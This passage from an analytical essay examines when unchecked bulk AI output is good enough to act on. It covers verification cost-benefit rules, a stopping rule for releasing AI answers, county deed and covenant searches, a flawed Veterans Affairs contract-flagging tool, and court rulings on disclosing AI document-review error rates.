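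Iteration is a good way to correct errors in most newly feasible work. A false discovery about mouse neurons will waste some laboratory's time, but it will then fail to replicate if somebody tries to repeat the experiment.

Checking the results of automated science takes readers, and they seem to be falling behind. In October 2026 arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more thin papers with a narrow scope. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Moderators only screen papers and don't check whether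 the results are right, so these numbers don't directly measure errors. But if moderators struggle even to screen 40,000 papers a month, probably no one is repeating the analyses in more than a small fraction of them.

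## When is a body of unchecked work good enough to act on?

Nobody will ever check most of the entries in an archive of a million deeds, or most of the papers posted to arXiv each month, but people will use many of them anyway. Whether they should depends on how many mistakes there are and how much harm a mistake would do.

### A rule for one item

It makes sense to check an item when:

chance of error × harm × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

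Suppose that 1.5% of the county's entries are wrong, the clerk catches two thirds of mistakes, and each five-minute check costs $2.50 in the clerk's time. Checking an entry then has a 1% chance of catching a mistake, so it pays for itself only if a mistake would cost more than $250.

A local historian might use the recorded prices to chart the housing market. A wrong price would cause perhaps $5 worth of trouble before somebody fixed it, so a $2.50 check would prevent only 5 cents of harm on average, and the historian should use the entries as they are. The county might want to destroy the paper originals. Nobody could then correct a mistake, which might cost an owner $20,000 in court. Each check would prevent $200 of harm on average, so the county should check every deed first. It could also keep the paper, which is probably cheaper and would let mistakes be corrected.

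The rule is most useful for deciding which items to check. In the earlier example, the AI labeled its work "confident" on 900,000 deeds and "unsure" on 100,000. If a mistake costs $100, the sums are:

| Group | Error rate | Harm prevented by one check | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.5% | $0.33 | $2.50 |
| Unsure | 10.5% | $7.00 | $2.50 |

Checking all the unsure deeds would cost $250,000, remove about 7,000 of the archive's 15,000 mistakes, and prevent $700,000 of harm. Checking the confident deeds as well would cost another $2.25 million and prevent another $300,000 of harm.

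The error rates come from samples of 200 deeds per group, but a larger sample almost certainly wouldn't change the decision. With these costs, a check is worth its cost when the error rate is above 3.75%. The 95% interval for the confident group ends at about 2.8%, and the interval for the unsure group starts at about 7%.

The rule undervalues the first few hundred checks because it counts only the mistake in the item being checked. If the clerk finds that the AI often records the mortgage amount instead of the sale price, the county can fix that mistake throughout the archive. A random audit of 400 deeds costs $1,000 and is usually worth it for an archive of a million, even if no single check would be worth its cost.

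### Why checking becomes the scarce resource

When a clerk had to type every entry by hand, a second reading roughly doubled the cost. But Santa Clara County in California had an AI model search 5.2 million pages of property records for $258 in computing, or about a two-hundredth of a cent per page. At that price, checking a page accounts for nearly all of the combined cost of searching and checking it.

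Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verification depends on human time and falls much more slowly. The amount of work AI can do therefore grows faster than the amount people can afford to check. They note that people could judge the output in seconds in the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

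They are most worried about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies have a reason to use such work unchecked because they keep the savings while others bear much of the harm. The rule for one item gives the same result. If a wrong entry costs an owner $20,000 but the county only $50, a check saves the county 50 cents on average, so a county that considers only its own budget won't pay $2.50 for one.

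Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of checkers, because people learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, which AI takes over. They warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence because the systems share blind spots. This fits the measurements of correlated errors described earlier.

The conclusion that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value of AI's output seems too strong for bulk work. It holds if people have to check every item. But when a decision depends only on the error rate, people can check a random sample, and the work of checking hardly grows with the output. The shortage of human checking is more serious for work like the synthesis statements in Kosmos's reports, where a single check can take many hours.

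### When may a system release its own answer?

Many AI systems write an answer, score it, revise it and score it again until it seems good enough. Every revision gives a wrong answer another chance at a lucky score, much as repeated looks at a sample give a bad archive extra chances to pass. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a rule for when such a system should stop and release its answer.

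The rule needs a pool of answers that got high scores but that a stricter check showed to be wrong. The system compares each new score with the n scores in this pool:

p = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

A small p means that even failures that look good rarely score this well. The system then places an imaginary bet, like the gamblers in the always-valid intervals. It starts with $1, and its money grows when p is small and shrinks when p is large. To limit wrong releases to 10%, the system releases an answer only when it has $10, and gives up if it runs out of attempts first.

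Cho and Sun tested this on programming tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which made ten attempts at each task. Each program's score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct.

| When the system releases | Releases on 30 tasks it never solved | Releases on 148 tasks it solved at least once | Wrong answers among releases on solved tasks |
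|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, 10% limit | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| When the scores are high and stable | 23% | 93% | 3% |
| When the model is confident | 77% | 78% | 12% |

The new rule is clearly safer than the two simpler ones, but it took about six attempts on average to release an answer, instead of two. It had no wrong releases in 30, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a true rate of up to 10%.

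One example in the paper reveals a weakness. On a pattern-matching task, the model's programs were wrong on all ten attempts but passed 29 of the 30 visible tests each time. The imaginary stake grew by about 19% per attempt and ended at $5.47, below the $10 needed to release the program. At that rate, it would have reached $10 on the 14th attempt, so the ten-attempt limit prevented a wrong release. With a 20% limit on wrong releases, the system needs only $5, and Cho and Sun report one wrong release in that setting, on the tenth attempt.

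The guarantee assumes that when a task is beyond the system, each new score is no more likely to be high than a random score from the pool, whatever the earlier scores were. Only about 21% of the pool scored as high as the pattern-matching programs, but a model that repeats the same mistake will get the same high score every time. Users of the rule should therefore keep the number of attempts small.

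The 10% limit also applies only to tasks that the system can't solve, so it doesn't limit the share of released answers that are wrong. Suppose the system releases a wrong answer on 10% of the tasks it can't solve and a correct answer on 77% of those it can. If it can't solve half of the tasks, about 11% of the released answers will be wrong. If it can't solve nine tenths of them, 54% will be. A county would need an audit to find out what share of its tasks the system can't solve, and to collect the known failures for the pool.

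### Three public reviews

A California law of 2021 requires every county to find and redact racial covenants, clauses in old deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a property. These covenants have been unenforceable since 1948. Santa Clara County has 24 million deed records on 84 million pages, and reading them all would take one person about 160 years. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small open model to search the 5.2 million pages from before 1980. Los Angeles County hired a private firm to do its search under a seven-year, $8 million contract.

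On 739 test pages, keyword searches wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without a covenant, partly because "white" is also a surname and a street name. The trained model flagged none of them. But the published rates imply that only 180 of the test pages had no covenant. Zero false alarms on 180 pages is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%, or almost 90,000 false alarms on 5.2 million pages. The model found only about 7,500 deeds with covenants, so the 0% rate wasn't enough to tell whether most of its flags would be right.

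The model did raise false alarms on the full archive. The county's test pages all dated from before the 1940s, but some deeds from the 1970s contain clauses forbidding racial discrimination, which the model wrongly flagged as covenants. Surani and colleagues removed most of these by discarding flags with less than 75% confidence. They then checked a random sample of 200 remaining flags and found two wrong, so precision was about 99%, with an interval from 96.4% to 99.7%. This is much better evidence than the 0%, because it comes from the archive the county was going to use.

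That sample can't show how many covenants the model missed. The model's recall was 99.4% on the test pages, but many of the labeled pages came from keyword searches, so they probably contained few oddly worded covenants. The county has a better reference from a 2022 pilot, in which two staff members read 89,000 pages and found roughly 400 covenants. That is about three times the model's rate, though the pages may have come from decades when covenants were common. Comparing the model's flags with the staff's findings on those same pages would give a useful estimate of what it misses.

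Even without that estimate, the county's decision to go ahead seems right. A wrong redaction would alter an official record, so the law requires the county's lawyers to approve each one, and they had confirmed more than 4,500 by the time the paper appeared. At the paper's rate of one minute per page, reading one page for each flagged deed takes about 125 hours. The county also keeps the original text. A missed covenant stays in the record, as it has for decades, but it is unenforceable and someone can still redact it later. The law also protects counties from liability for both kinds of mistake.

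STARA listed the reports that San Francisco's laws require, and officials then consulted the departments concerned before proposing which ones to cut. A department can say whether a report still exists and how much work it takes. But it isn't an impartial judge of whether the report is useful, because it has to write the report for other people, so the city should also ask the people who read it.

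A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows what can happen with weaker checks. In June 2025, the news organization ProPublica examined an AI tool that an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency had built to find contracts Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000. It processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

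ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. ProPublica couldn't determine how many others had been cancelled or soon would be, or whether the tool's flag was the reason. The engineer told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. A department spokesman defended the contract review as a common-sense precedent.

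Sorting the list by value would have exposed the thousand identical figures in a minute. Judging whether a contract is essential is much harder, because there is no accepted standard and the answer may depend on pages the tool never read. Cancelling a contract can also interrupt care or research in ways that a later correction won't undo. Two hours of expert review for each of the 2,000 flagged contracts would take about 4,000 hours, which is well worth it if it prevents even a few harmful cancellations.

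### Who can demand to see the evidence?

In most bulk reviews, only the organization that ran the AI can measure how well the AI did. A party to a lawsuit has to rely on its opponent's search for documents, so US courts have begun to decide when the opponent must share those measurements.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse the company of running an illegal monopoly. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, then used aiR, the tool from the Redgrave study, to pick out the relevant ones while people checked samples. The subscribers asked for the error rate, the elusion estimates and the number of human reviewers. The judge refused in an order filed on July 1, 2026. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) report two reasons for her decision in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*. The parties' own agreement required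 LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using such software, and the subscribers had pointed only to the large number of documents, not to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over.

There are good reasons for this approach. A company usually knows best how to search its own files, and arguments about the search rarely help decide who should win the lawsuit. If general distrust of AI were enough to justify an inquiry, any lawsuit could lead to a second dispute about the software. The subscribers also hadn't objected to the search strings when LinkedIn disclosed them.

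The weakness is that people can't easily point to a document they have never seen. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the party handing over documents has the data needed to measure elusion. LinkedIn was already checking samples, so reporting how many documents it had checked and how many were wrong would have taken very little extra work.

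One day later, another judge in the same district took a different view in a case the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had brought against Uber. Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents as relevant. Uber attributed this to its broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers' standard was too narrow. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the judge wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant when they first trained the software.

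If the FTC found nothing relevant in a sample of 300 rejected documents, at most about 1% of the rejected documents would be relevant, and the reviewers would have accepted at least 92% of the relevant documents in the set they reviewed. But the sample tests only the reviewers' standard, not what the software missed when it later applied that standard to the rest of the files.

Uber had itself won the right to inspect samples a year earlier, in the lawsuits over sexual assaults by its drivers. That dispute concerned social media posts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had selected, apparently without AI. Under the procedure summarized in the Northern District of California's *In re Uber* order of June 9 (2025), Uber could choose up to three weeks for each year, and the plaintiff had to hand over everything posted in those weeks on up to three accounts. The court's reason, quoted in Favro's *2026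 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, was that whether a post is relevant "may sometimes be a subjective question".

That is a strong argument for showing the actual items. The Redgrave study showed that a party's own check won't reveal a faulty standard. But sharing items can be intrusive, and these plaintiffs had to show unrelated private posts to the company they were suing. The samples also couldn't give an unbiased error rate, because Uber chose the weeks.

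None of these orders sets a general rule. In *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026), Berman, Ghavi and colleagues note that courts have long disagreed about how much of the process a party must reveal, and they expect this to continue where the parties have no agreement. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers to agree on this at the start of a case. The parties in *James v. Cerebras* did so in July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes their agreement, which covers the model and its version, all the prompts, notice of any prompt change within three business days, the file types the AI can't read, and how many discarded documents people must sample.

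The agreement also sets an expected elusion rate of no more than 3%, which allows very low recall. An AI that correctly picked 3,000 relevant documents out of 200,000 could miss almost 6,000 others, for a recall of about 34%, and still meet the limit. A minimum recall would have been a better condition.

A sensible default would be for the party that ran the review to share its sample sizes and error counts on request, since doing so takes little effort and reveals no private documents. If there is a real dispute about the standard, it should also share randomly chosen items.

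### What to disclose

People who use a published list of crimes or a database of deeds usually have no agreement to enforce and no judge to ask. They can assess the work only from what its makers disclose, and a single accuracy figure isn't enough.

The most important thing to disclose is the sampling design: what the sample was drawn from, how the items were randomly selected, how many items people checked in each group, and whether anyone had used those items to adjust the AI. For example, only one of Santa Clara's two precision figures, the one from the archive, describes the county's results.

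Readers also need to know who decided which items were wrong, what rules they followed, and whether they saw the AI's answer first. If the makers planted errors to test the checkers, they should report how many the checkers caught. Every rate needs an interval and the raw counts, so that others can recalculate it. The report should give precision and recall separately, and state that recall is unknown if nobody sampled the discarded items.

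Known gaps belong next to the results, where people who copy the data will see them. Last, users need a dated list of corrections, including changes to totals, and a way to report mistakes. Even then, an outdated figure can remain elsewhere, as one did on STARA's own web page.

For the invented county archive, all this would fit in a short notice:

> An AI system read 1,000,000 deeds in March and recorded the date and sale price of each. After the last change to the AI's instructions, a computer drew 400 deeds at random. The county clerk read each original before seeing the AI's entry, and a title examiner settled doubtful cases. Six entries were wrong, or 1.5% (95% interval: 0.55% to 3.2%). In a separate test, the clerk caught 40 of 60 planted mistakes, so the true rate may be nearer 2.3%. One box of deeds from 1931 is missing. Some deeds appear twice because owners recorded them again,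 so counting entries doesn't give the number of sales. Any entry used in a legal matter needs to be checked against the original first. The recorder's office corrects reported mistakes within ten days and publishes a list of every change.
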